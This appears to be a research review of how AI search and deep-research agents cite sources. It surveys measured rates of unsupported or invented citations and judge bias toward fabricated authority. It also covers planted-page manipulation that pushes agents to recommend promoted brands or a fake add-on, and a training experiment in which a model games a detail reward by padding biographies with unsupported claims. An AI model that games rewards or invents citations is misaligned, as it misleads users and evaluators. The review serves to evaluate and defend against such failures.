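The fullest measurement comes from Seo and colleagues, who built the CiteTrace dataset. In March and April 2026 they put 11,200 questions to ten models with web search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The questions came from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and covered subjects from medicine and law to cooking and bicycle repair. In the prompt, they asked for an accurate and comprehensive answer but did not specify how many sources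 to cite or what kind.

The answers contained about 1.27 million citations. Seo and colleagues downloaded the cited pages where they could and removed unusable citations, which left 761,495. An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then assessed each one. Every citation received three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure:

- fidelity, which measures how well the page supports the sentence that cites it;
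- suitability, which measures whether that type of source is credible enough for the subject;
- alignment, which measures whether the page's purpose fits the question (a sales page is a poor fit for a factual question).

The judge sorted each page into one of ten subjects and one of six types, such as official body, research paper or blog, and a fixed table gave each combination a suitability score. Blogs score 1 on medicine but 4 on everyday subjects. Ten specialists per subject rated the same combinations, and their consensus differed from the table by less than two points in every case.

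Of the citations, 30.6% failed on fidelity, 27.1% on suitability and 5.1% on alignment. The three kinds of failure were close to statistically independent. If fidelity and suitability failures were exactly independent, (1 − 0.306) × (1 − 0.271), or about 51%, of citations would pass both checks. An evidence score that gave every real citation the same bonus would therefore give nearly half its bonuses to citations that failed at least one of the two.

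### Claims missing from the cited page

The detailed results show that most of the failures in the 30.6% were simpler than distorting a source, which is how Seo and colleagues describe them.

| Judge's verdict | Share of citations | Counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The page supports the claim | 61.2% | No |
| The answer exaggerates the claim | 7.1% | No |
| The page supports the opposite conclusion | 1.1% | No |
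| The page is only loosely related to the claim | 6.1% | Yes |
| The main claim is not on the page | 24.5% | Yes |

In four out of five failures, the cited page did not contain the claim. The headline rate excludes exaggerations and contradictions, which could badly mislead a reader. Including them would raise the rate to 38.8%.

One citation that failed all three tests was to a probiotics seller's blog. Asked whether probiotics lower the chance of getting sick after swimming in dirty water, Perplexity's Sonar model cited the blog for its claim that commercial sources recommend daily spore probiotics and prebiotics for swimmers. The text that Seo and colleagues retrieved from the blog was about chlorine and bromine, which it described as toxic chemicals that also kill good bacteria. It contained none of the six key terms they searched for, such as "spore probiotic" and "diarrhea".

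Another of their examples is much less convincing. A user asked what definition of "significant" would make it true that 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. OpenAI's GPT-5 replied that about 99.4% did not die, but that counting only deaths was a trivially narrow standard. It cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which estimated 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths. The judge gave this the lowest fidelity score, and Seo and colleagues call the content fabricated because "99.4%" does not appear on the page. But the CDC's numbers imply that 0.63% of infected people died, so about 99.4% did not. The page is good evidence for that number, although the remark about a narrow standard was an opinion GPT-5 added.

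So the 30.6% probably includes some reasonable inferences. It also includes true claims attached to the wrong page. In one case, a Grok model correctly described the structure of an image-recognition network but cited a tutorial that didn't contain those details, so the citation deserves no weight.

Seo and colleagues did not measure whether answers were correct, so their results don't show how often bad citations accompany wrong answers. When they asked how much vitamin A is in a gram of fish oil, all ten models concluded that ordinary fish oil contains very little, yet the share of citations that failed the fidelity test ranged from 0% for both Anthropic models to 100% for two others.

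### Faithful models with weaker sources

The models that represented their sources most faithfully often chose less suitable ones. The table shows six of the ten.

| Model | Failed fidelity | Failed suitability | Citations to official bodies | Citations to blogs and social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 11.8% | 34.5% |
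| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% |

When a user asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku 4.5 cited a fitness app's blog. The cited sentence matched the page almost word for word, so the citation scored 5 for fidelity and would have passed a support check. But a blog scores only 1 for suitability on a medical question.

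Seo and colleagues suspect that much of the difference comes from the search tools, because models from the same company scored similarly. The company accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation between models, depending on the score. Perplexity's reasoning model failed the fidelity test about half as often as its ordinary model (18.0% against 34.1%), but it was no better at choosing suitable sources. This fits the idea that a model can learn to use its search results more carefully without getting better results. But the companies also train their models differently, and Seo and colleagues could not separate the effect of training from that of the search tools.

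A system does not have to choose between faithfulness and good sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly on both, and the apparent trade-off depends heavily on the contrast between OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

That contrast may also be partly due to how the cited text was collected. Anthropic's and Google's systems return it in a separate field. For the other three companies, Seo and colleagues took two sentences around each citation marker. Those sentences could include statements the source was never meant to support, which would make these companies' models look less faithful than they are. Anthropic's field may also hold words copied from the source instead of the model's own sentence, as the near-perfect match in the blood-donation example suggests. If so, the judge was sometimes comparing the source's own words with the source, and Anthropic's failure rate would be too low.

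### Longer lists of citations

In answers with one to five citations, 33.7% of citations failed the fidelity test and 22.4% failed the suitability test. In answers with more than 20, 28.2% failed the fidelity test and 31.7% failed the suitability test. A system that checked only whether pages supported their claims would therefore rate the longer lists as more reliable and miss the decline in source quality.

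The two changes nearly cancel out. If the faults are independent, about 51% of citations in the short lists pass both tests, compared with 49% in the long ones. A rule that counts citations still gives the long lists far more weight, and about half of that weight comes from citations that fail at least one test.

These results don't show that asking an agent for more citations makes it more faithful. The long lists came disproportionately from models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a low fidelity failure rate for whatever reason. But in four of the five pairs of models from the same company, the model that cited more sources also had the higher fidelity failure rate, and the two xAI models cited about equally often.

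Strict penalties also work poorly when agents cite many sources. Between 71% and 96% of answers, depending on the model, contained at least one citation that failed one of the three tests. If a system checked every citation and cancelled an agent's whole bonus after one failure, most agents would lose their bonuses, including many with right answers. Such a rule works better if it checks citations at random or bases the penalty on the share of citations that fail.

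### Gaps in the sample

Seo and colleagues could retrieve the pages for only 63.2% of the citations. Forums, blogs and social media, which are often unsuitable sources, blocked their software most often, so Seo and colleagues describe the failure rates they report as lower bounds. But their software also had trouble with PDF files, many of which came from official bodies and researchers. Losing those raises the measured share of unsuitable sources, so it isn't clear whether the reported rates are too high or too low overall.

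They also chose communities where businesses have a reason to influence the answers, which may have produced more weak sources than everyday questions would. One small model, released in 2024, produced every score. In a test on 200 citations, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 90.5% of the time on fidelity and 83% on the type of source. That is good agreement, but a bias in the model would affect the whole dataset.

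The suitability scores also depend on designers' decisions. In medicine, law and finance, 38.3% of citations failed, compared with 21.1% in other subjects. Part of that gap comes from the scoring table itself, because no type of source can score below 3 on shopping, travel, work or everyday life. The table also gives every blog on a subject the same score, even if one blog on heart disease is by a specialist and another is anonymous.

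### Deep research reports

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested deep research agents, which read more before they write, in August 2025. It used 303 questions, some on debated issues and others from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. It split each report into statements and had GPT-5 compare every statement with every source the report listed. A statement counted as unsupported if no listed source backed it, and a citation counted as accurate if the source it pointed to backed the statement.

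| Deep research agent | Sources listed per report | Listed but never cited | Relevant statements unsupported | Citations accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.3 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 33.2 | 14.5% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat | 57.2 | 66.3% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 7.7 | 57.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |

YouChat listed three times as many sources as GPT-5, but its reports never cited two thirds of them. A score based on the length of the source list would have favored YouChat, whose reports were much less reliable. Deep research can still help, since only 31.4% of GPT-5's citations were accurate with ordinary search.

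The highest unsupported rates should be treated with caution. They cover only statements that GPT-5 judged relevant to the question, about seven per report for Perplexity. The software could not open about 15% of source addresses, so some statements may have been counted as unsupported for that reason. GPT-5's verdicts on support correlated only moderately (0.62) with human ones. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in a table but 40.3% in the text.

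Venkit and colleagues also found that, on debated issues, between 55% and 95% of the deep research reports were one-sided, meaning that they did not include statements both for and against. Checking individual citations would not reveal this problem, because every citation in a one-sided report could be accurate.

Failure rates are somewhat lower in financial research. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four deep research agents write investment reports on large US companies and used language models to compare the claims with the cited pages. The claim was missing from the cited page in 11.2% of cases for OpenAI's agent, 17.3% for Gemini, 18.5% for Perplexity and 34.1% for Grok. All four agents made more mistakes with numbers than with descriptions. For Grok, the cited pages supported 50.2% of numerical claims and 61.9% of descriptive ones. This is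 a concern for evidence scores because a precise figure with a reference looks like especially strong evidence.

The way these systems pass information along may be part of the explanation. Many deep research systems are teams of agents, in which one searches, another takes notes and a lead agent writes the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked about 200 sentences from most of the agents in three open-source systems against the material each agent had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, excerpts from single pages were faulty only 3.8% of the time. Summaries that combined several pages had mistakes in 62.0% of sentences, including missing citations and unsupported claims.

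The lead agent introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of its errors were claims its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues then told the lead agent to avoid uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised the share of claims supported by their cited sources by about five percentage points. This modest gain supports the case for having a checker read the original page instead of an agent's summary of it.

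### How readily agents endorse planted pages

Agents usually misread sources by accident. They may also repeat a falsehood after correctly reading a page that someone planted. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren et al., 2026) measured how often planted pages lead an agent to recommend something it shouldn't.

They wrote 44 questions that called for a recommendation on health, finance, law or consumer technology, and chose a brand to promote for each. They inserted fake pages into stored search results, without publishing anything online. Thirteen models answered every question under six kinds of manipulation and once with clean results. An LLM judge decided whether each final answer recommended the promoted brand.

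| Manipulation | Average success rate | Highest rate for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text or a misleading search summary (three versions) | 0.3–2.4% | 18.2% |
| One page that appeared authoritative | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that appeared to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cited one another | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Across all six kinds of manipulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the promoted brand, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%.

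Chen and colleagues varied the number of fake pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three, when the pages were different and seemed to agree. Repeating the same page made little difference. Removing duplicates, as some evidence-weighting systems do, would therefore not stop somebody who writes several different pages. A system that adds weight for each distinct source would have the same weakness.

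Adding a warning about manipulated sources to the prompt reduced Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 31.4% to 24.6% and that of another model, MiniMax-M2.7, from 17.4% to 6.1%.

These rates apply only when the fake pages have already reached the search results, which is often the hard part, and they don't measure how often that happens. About 30% of the genuine results contained only a short excerpt, which may have made the fake pages more persuasive by comparison.

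A model with a low rate in the main test could still judge sources poorly in another. Chen and colleagues also asked models for add-ons to OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, and supplied three fake pages about an add-on that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended installing it in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, but with clean search results it also wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases. An agent can resist planted sources by distrusting good ones too, which would make it miss right answers in a vote.

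### An invented disease

Researchers have also tried this on the open web. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that a team published information about an invented disease, and chatbots began to describe it as real. The team called it bixonimania and presented it as an eye condition. According to Mind Matters, quoting Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 account, major AI systems were repeating the invention within weeks.

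The papers contained several clues that they were fake. Their lead author worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city, and the acknowledgements thanked a professor at the Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*. The text stated that "this entire paper is made up". The condition's name was also suspicious, because the ending "-mania" is used in psychiatry, not eye medicine.

In this documented case, false papers misled deployed chatbots, but no evidence-weighted vote was involved. Such a vote would face the same problem, because an accurate citation of the paper would pass both an existence check and a support check, neither of which tests whether the contents are true. A planted page may get a better fidelity score than an honest one, because its publisher can state the desired claim plainly and leave out the qualifications a careful researcher would include.

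A suitability score offers some protection. CiteTrace, for example, doesn't count preprints as research papers, and a blog about a medical condition would get the lowest score. But a system has to judge the type of source partly from its appearance, which the publisher controls. A checker that saw only the cited passage could have missed the confession in the bixonimania paper. Reading the whole paper should have exposed it, but a serious attempt to deceive would not include a confession.

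False sources can also seem more credible when other people cite them. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the fake papers as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, which later retracted their article. Before the retraction, someone looking for independent evidence could have found a peer-reviewed article that relied on the fakes.

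## Whether citing sources raises an answer's score regardless of its truth

A bad citation distorts a vote only if it raises its answer's score. A system that adds a fixed bonus per citation does this by design. But many systems let an LLM judge choose the answer, and developers also train models on the preferences of LLM judges and people. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether these judges and people favor answers simply for having citations.

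### Invented authority and LLM judges

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had an LLM judge compare two answers before and after adding an invented book citation to one of them. Nothing else changed, so a judge that switched to the cited answer was probably responding to the citation. The test used 150 pairs of answers and was one of twelve, each for a different bias. The paper also cites earlier experiments by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, in which fabricated citations made judges less accurate.

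In a related experiment from *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges to rate answers overall and on five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall rating was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. They then altered one model's answers. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by only 13%, while making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%. A false reference may therefore also lower a score only slightly, but this experiment did not test that.

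Newer judges still have trouble with false authority. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. In each pair, another model added institution names, academic jargon and invented citations to the wrong answer, while the right answer stayed plain. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer with ordinary instructions, with a warning about this kind of bias, and after criticizing and reconsidering its own first verdict.

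| Judge | Ordinary instructions | With a warning | After self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With ordinary instructions, Gemma did about as well as a coin toss.

The main results don't include the judges' accuracy on unaltered pairs, so they don't show exactly how many mistakes the false authority caused. The nearest comparison is a second test that Yin and colleagues built from the same collection of questions, in which the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one hesitant. The three judges chose correctly 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of the time. The questions were therefore probably not too hard, and false authority misled the judges much more than a confident tone did. But the effect of the citations can't be separated from that of the jargon and the famous names.

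Of the 106 mistakes Claude Opus 4.6 made with ordinary instructions, the warning corrected 62 and self-criticism only 28. When self-criticism failed, the model typically recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but kept its verdict and concluded that the verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

The warning may have improved the judges' scores by teaching them to distrust all citations rather than to tell good ones from bad. Every citation in this test was fake and attached to the wrong answer, so a judge that always chose the answer without citations would have scored 100%. In a real vote, the agent with citations is sometimes the one that found the right page, and a judge that distrusts all citations would ignore that advantage.

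### The public and the researchers

Two large platforms have measured how people respond to citations. On both, a user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from the general public in the spring of 2025 on models that searched the web and cited what they found. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one that audited 111 million references) collected more than 20,000 votes on questions about scientific literature. Its first 102 voters were researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training.

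Both groups analyzed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how strong each competitor is from the results of paired contests. They added a term for the features of the answers:

log(odds that A beats B) = sA − sB + γz

Here sA and sB are the strengths of the two models that wrote the answers, and z is the normalized difference between the answers on some feature, such as the number of citations. The coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning votes. If the models are equally strong and z is 1, answer A has a 56.7% chance of winning when γ is 0.27 and a 46.2% chance when γ is −0.154.

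| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More citations that support their claims | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, counted together with contradicting ones |
| More citations that contradict their claims | No significant effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

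On Search Arena, an irrelevant citation was associated with almost as large an advantage in votes as a supporting one. On SciArena, bad citations hurt an answer about as much as good ones helped it. A model trained on Search Arena votes could learn to add citations regardless of their relevance, while one trained on SciArena votes would learn to choose them carefully.

The public's preferences would also be a poor guide to which sources are suitable. With the number of citations held constant, answers did slightly better if they cited technology sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), community platforms such as Substack (0.061) or social media (0.057), and slightly worse if they cited Wikipedia (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues looked at losing answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest two legitimate reasons for the result. The articles were often long and only broadly related to the question,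 and some questions needed more recent information. In one example, a user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports section.

These are correlations, and the figures for good and bad citations on Search Arena come from only about 800 conversations, which a language model labeled. Length could explain part of the result, because users liked longer answers, and an answer that makes more claims has room for more citations of every kind. Many of the irrelevant citations also came close to supporting their claims. For example, the page might cover a related subject, or the claim might differ subtly from the source. A user would have had to read the page closely to notice the problem.

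### Variety and repetition

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) asked four open LLMs to choose between pairs of answers that people had already judged, so that their choices could be compared. The models were Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Skywork-Critic. The study used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA, a smaller collection of science questions with votes by PhD-level annotators. Each model saw every pair in both orders, because judges sometimes favor whichever answer comes first.

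They separated the number of citations from their variety. Variety is the Shannon entropy of the citations,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has four citations and a variety of 2. If it cites each of those papers twice, it has eight citations but its variety is still 2. Eight different papers would give it eight citations and a variety of 3.

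The table shows how a one-standard-deviation advantage on each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding constant the other features, the answer's length and the distinctiveness of its content.

| Collection and feature | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| SciArena: more varied citations | +1.8 points | +5.2 to +7.5 points |
| SciArena: more citations | −3.5 points | −12.8 for Skywork, −2.1 for Llama, no significant effect for the other two |
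| ResearchQA: more varied citations | +11.7 points | +7.8 for Llama, +8.8 for Gemma, no significant effect for the other two |
| ResearchQA: more citations | −6.5 points | No comparable penalty |
| ResearchQA: citations that don't match the reference list | −10.1 points | No comparable penalty |

On SciArena, people preferred fewer but more varied citations, and the judges preferred variety more strongly than people did. On ResearchQA, people had the stronger preference for variety, but the ResearchQA estimates are less certain because they come from only 169 comparisons of the same two models.

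Hou and colleagues' finding that people prefer fewer citations seems to contradict the slightly positive coefficient of 0.039 that Zhao and colleagues found on the same platform. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. When variety is held constant, an answer gains citations mainly by citing the same sources again, so Hou and colleagues found a dislike of repetition, not of a long list of different sources. Zhao and colleagues did not separate the two, and a liking for new sources could roughly cancel out a dislike of repeated ones.

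These results give little support to the idea that LLM judges simply count citations. None of the four clearly preferred answers with more citations on SciArena, and Skywork, the only one trained specifically to judge answers, strongly preferred answers with fewer. But an agent that wanted to impress them could cite many different sources once each. Inventing references would make this easy, and the judges could not open the sources.

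Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment that tests cause and effect more directly. In each ResearchQA pair, they picked one answer at random and damaged its reference list, without touching the text of the answer. They did this in four ways:

- moving every publication date into the future;
- replacing every date with a wrong date in the past;
- scrambling the words of every title;
- swapping the web addresses among the references, so that titles no longer matched their links.

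The first three changes made every judge less likely to choose the damaged answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the addresses had a smaller effect, of 2.0 to 4.0 points, which was statistically significant for only two judges.

The judges did respond to the reference list, but not in proportion to how serious the faults were. Every judge took off more points for wrong past dates than for impossible future dates, by a margin of 2.7 to 9.2 points, although a careful reader would notice the future dates first. Swapped addresses, which would send a reader to the wrong page, lowered scores the least, since a swapped address looks as credible as a correct one.

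### Expertise, access or the type of question

Irrelevant citations helped on Search Arena but hurt on SciArena, which may partly be because the two groups measured different things. SciArena's figure combines irrelevant citations with contradicting ones. If researchers marked answers down heavily for contradicting citations and ignored irrelevant ones, the combined coefficient would still be negative. But contradicting citations would have to be fairly common, and in the CiteTrace dataset of Seo and colleagues they were far rarer than citations to pages that were only loosely related or lacked the claim. If the proportions on SciArena were similar, the combined figure would mostly reflect irrelevant citations, and the two results would conflict.

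Expertise is the most natural explanation. A researcher may know a paper well enough to see that it doesn't support a claim, without opening it. The ResearchQA annotators were specialists too, and they penalized answers whose citations did not match the reference list. But the first researchers on SciArena also had an hour of training on how to vote, which could have made them more careful about any feature of an answer. Neither platform showed the same answers to experts and the public, so their responses to bad citations can't be compared directly. However, Miroyan and colleagues had three experts vote on 100 Search Arena comparisons that users had already voted on. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, when random voting would give 50%. This shows that the users were not voting at random, but it doesn't show whether the experts judged citations differently.

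Another possible explanation is that the people who voted on SciArena and ResearchQA could open the cited papers, while the LLM judges could not. This might explain why the judges missed citations to the wrong page, but not why they failed to penalize mismatches in ResearchQA, which are visible in the answer itself. For example, the text might cite source 7 when the list has only six entries. Access also matters only if readers use it. Search Arena users could have looked up their sources too, since these were web pages.

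The type of question could also matter. Only 19.3% of Search Arena prompts asked for a simple fact. Many others asked for analysis, recommendations or help with writing, and someone choosing a laptop may find a cited page useful even if it doesn't support the sentence that cites it. SciArena users asked about research, so the papers were part of what they wanted to know. Some evidence suggests that superficial preferences vary with the type of question. On Search Arena, the preference for longer answers was less than half as strong for simple factual questions (0.156) as overall (0.334). But Miroyan and colleagues labeled citations in only about 100 conversations of each type, which is probably too few to measure how the effect of bad citations varies.

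The platforms also differed in how they supplied evidence, which may matter at least as much as these three differences. On SciArena, both models received the same 30 excerpts and abstracts, so an answer with more citations did not come from a more thorough search. On Search Arena, each model ran its own searches. A version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that took in more search results won 63.9% of its contests on average, compared with 57.6% for a version that took in fewer. Models that took in more results also cited more sources. More citations on Search Arena may therefore have indicated better research, and users could have preferred the research even if some of the citations were irrelevant.

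This would make the public's behavior more sensible than it first appears, and adding an irrelevant citation to a finished answer might not win it any votes. Neither platform added or removed citations at random, so neither tested this. The experiments that did change the references, by Ye, Yin and Hou and their colleagues, all used LLM judges.

Researchers' votes are hard to replace with an LLM judge. Zhao and colleagues gave 2,000 of the SciArena comparisons to a range of models, and the best of them, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the human vote 65.1% of the time. When a second researcher from a similar field judged the same answers, the two researchers agreed 82% of the time.

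### Whether models learn to cite for the score

Naboulsi used his 900 questions on law, science and medicine to test whether training that rewards sourced answers leads models to invent references. He publicly registered his hypotheses and methods before querying any model, so that he could not adjust them to fit the results. The main analysis covered twelve versions of open models from three series. Each series had one version saved before the later training and three saved during or after it. Every version answered each question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers.

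| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Later training increases invention most when the real sources are obscure | Not supported |
| Asking for citations increases invention more in models that have had later training | Supported |
| A model's internal activity separates its real citations from its invented ones | Supported in one small model; the planned test on a larger model did not take place |
| A judge that sees only the surface features of citations prefers models that have had later training | Supported, but almost entirely because they cite more |

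The first prediction came closest to testing whether models invent citations for reward. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. A model with a poor memory can't produce the right reference for the last two kinds, so if poor memory were the only reason it invented citations, it should behave much the same on both.

On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% before the later training to 56.7% after it. But the increase was about as steep on questions with well-known sources. With twelve models, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Naboulsi added three more models, which raised this chance to 83%, and again found no sign of the predicted pattern. The estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

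The timing of the increase also fits the reward explanation poorly. Most of it had happened by the end of the first stage of later training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The odds of an invented citation were about 10 times their original level after that stage and about 17 times after the next two, which train the model on preferences and rewards. Imitating examples could teach a model to cite sources without any reward for doing so. But whoever chose the examples may have favored answers with references, so rewards could still have had an indirect influence.

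Some of the increase is also because the original models rarely cited anything. In one series, 5.3% of answers contained a citation before the later training, and 76.3% did at the end. An answer without citations cannot contain a fake one, so the earlier models' low rate of fake citations does not show that they were careful.

The second prediction had much better support. Asking for citations raised the rate from 34% to 74% in the models with later training but lowered it from 9% to below 1% in the three original models, mostly because those three stopped citing. In a fourth original model, Qwen2.5-72B, the rate rose from 48% to 72%, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. In the larger set of fifteen models, the odds ratio for the effect fell from 6.75 to 2.28 once he accounted for the number of citations. So a good part of the problem was that models with later training cited more when asked, and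 each extra citation was another chance to invent something.

For the third prediction, Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Tülu-3-8B, as it wrote citations. Given one real and one invented citation from questions it had not seen, the classifier ranked them correctly 88.6% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance at this task. The model's activity therefore differs between real and invented citations, but this doesn't show that the model internally represents the invented ones as fake.

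### A judge that counts

The fourth prediction concerns the reward. Naboulsi built an artificial judge whose inputs were four features of an answer's citations: how many there were, whether their format was standard, whether the authors looked plausible, and whether the journals or other venues did. The inputs did not include whether the cited works existed. He trained the judge on answers from one family of models and tested it on 3,600 pairs of answers from another. Each pair contained one answer from an original model and one from the same model after its later training.

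| Pairs included | How often the judge preferred the model with later training |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 86% |
| Numbers of citations differ by at most one | 79% |
| Numbers of citations are equal | 52% |

The middle row was the planned test of whether the number of citations explained the preference. It was too weak because it still allowed comparisons between an answer with one citation and an answer with none, which were the most common kind. Naboulsi added the last row after seeing the data. The judge expressed a preference in only 48 of that row's 904 pairs, and the other 856 were ties. When both answers had the same number of citations, plausible names and tidy formatting made almost no difference.

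A reward based on the number of citations would therefore favor models that invent many of them. This doesn't show that companies use such a reward. The judge was much simpler than a real one, and the LLM judges that Hou and colleagues tested did not generally prefer longer lists. Naboulsi also didn't change any model's reward during training, which would be necessary to show that rewards cause models to invent citations.

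### The trouble with the verifier

All of these rates of invention depend on correctly identifying fake citations, which proved difficult. An automatic verifier first looked up each of the 40,840 citations in four databases of academic work and one of US court decisions. It classified 21.7% as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. Naboulsi labeled 50 citations by hand without seeing the verifier's results, which matched his labels only 46% of the time. One reason was that the verifier could not distinguish works that don't exist from works its databases don't cover.

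He therefore added an LLM judge that could search the web and open pages, and had it review every citation the verifier had not confirmed as real. Agreement with the hand labels rose to 96%. But 88% of the citations in that sample were real, so always answering "real" would have scored 88%. The difference was four citations, which was not statistically significant.

On a harder second sample of 150 citations, chosen to include more fakes, the combined system was right 72% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "real", and it caught 78% of the fakes. The original plan was to accept the verifier's verdict whenever it called a citation real, but only 12 of 20 such verdicts in this sample were correct. Naboulsi then had the judge review another 6,852 citations that the plan would have accepted.

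This correction changed the size of the main result. Asking for citations raised the rate of invention in models with later training from 32% to 57% under the original plan, and from 34% to 74% in the corrected analysis. It raised the rate by 13 percentage points more than asking for a longer answer did under the original plan, and by 28 points more after the correction. The direction was the same both times, but the exact rates deserve less confidence than the comparison.

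The judge also began labeling more citations as fabricated partway through its work. The share rose from 37% of the first 16,500 citations to 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of material was nearly the same. For a time the judge looked things up less, but the share was still 50% after its lookups recovered. Naboulsi detected no difference in how the shift affected the training stages and found only limited signs of a difference between prompts. Only he labeled citations by hand, so nobody has measured how often a second person would agree with him.

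### Rewarding detail during training

A training experiment on a related feature shows how much a model's behavior can shift when the reward does change. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward was mainly the sum of three scores between 0 and 1. Detail was the number of checkable claims divided by 15, capped at 1. Correctness was the share of those claims supported by the opening of the person's Wikipedia article. An LLM judge scored the quality of the writing. In one version of the training, Wong and colleagues doubled the weight on detail.

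| Model | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained with equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Trained with double weight on detail | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

With equal weights, the model became more accurate and slightly more detailed. When detail counted double, it filled its paragraphs with exact dates, names of institutions and award years, most of which the article didn't support. These scores imply about 14 claims per biography, of which only one or two were supported. The model trained with equal weights made between five and six claims, of which two or three were supported. The padded biographies therefore seem to have contained fewer supported facts in total, as well as a smaller share. Some unsupported claims may have been true, because the checker saw only the start of each article.

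A citation bonus has a similar structure to the experiment's reward for detail. Both reward something that is easy to add, and the reward can exceed the penalty for getting it wrong. Including correctness in the experiment's reward did not prevent padding, because the scores were added and a high score for detail could offset a low one for correctness. Even with equal weights, the padded biographies would have scored about 1.46, compared with no more than 1.40 for the more accurate ones. Multiplying detail by correctness would reverse the order, giving 0.11 for the padded biographies and 0.18 for the more accurate ones.

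## How well automated checks catch bad citations

An automated check can accept a bad citation, which inflates an answer's weight in the vote, or reject a good one, which takes weight from an agent that did its research. Existing tools are good at spotting references that don't exist but much less reliable at deciding whether a real page supports a claim.

### Checking that a reference exists

The simplest tool is urlhealth, which Rao and colleagues released with their measurements of invented web addresses. It uses the same archive test to tell invented addresses from real pages that have gone offline. If a page neither loads nor is clearly missing, for example because of a timeout or a block on automated visitors, the tool marks the address as unknown.

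Rao and colleagues gave the tool to three models answering 435 expert-written questions. The models could check the addresses they cited and replace any that failed. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The true rates of broken addresses are probably higher, because urlhealth could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If that share holds for each model, the rates rise by one or two percentage points. One of the paper's tables also lists GPT-5.1's rate as 2.4% instead of 0.6%, perhaps because that table includes addresses the model proposed and later dropped.

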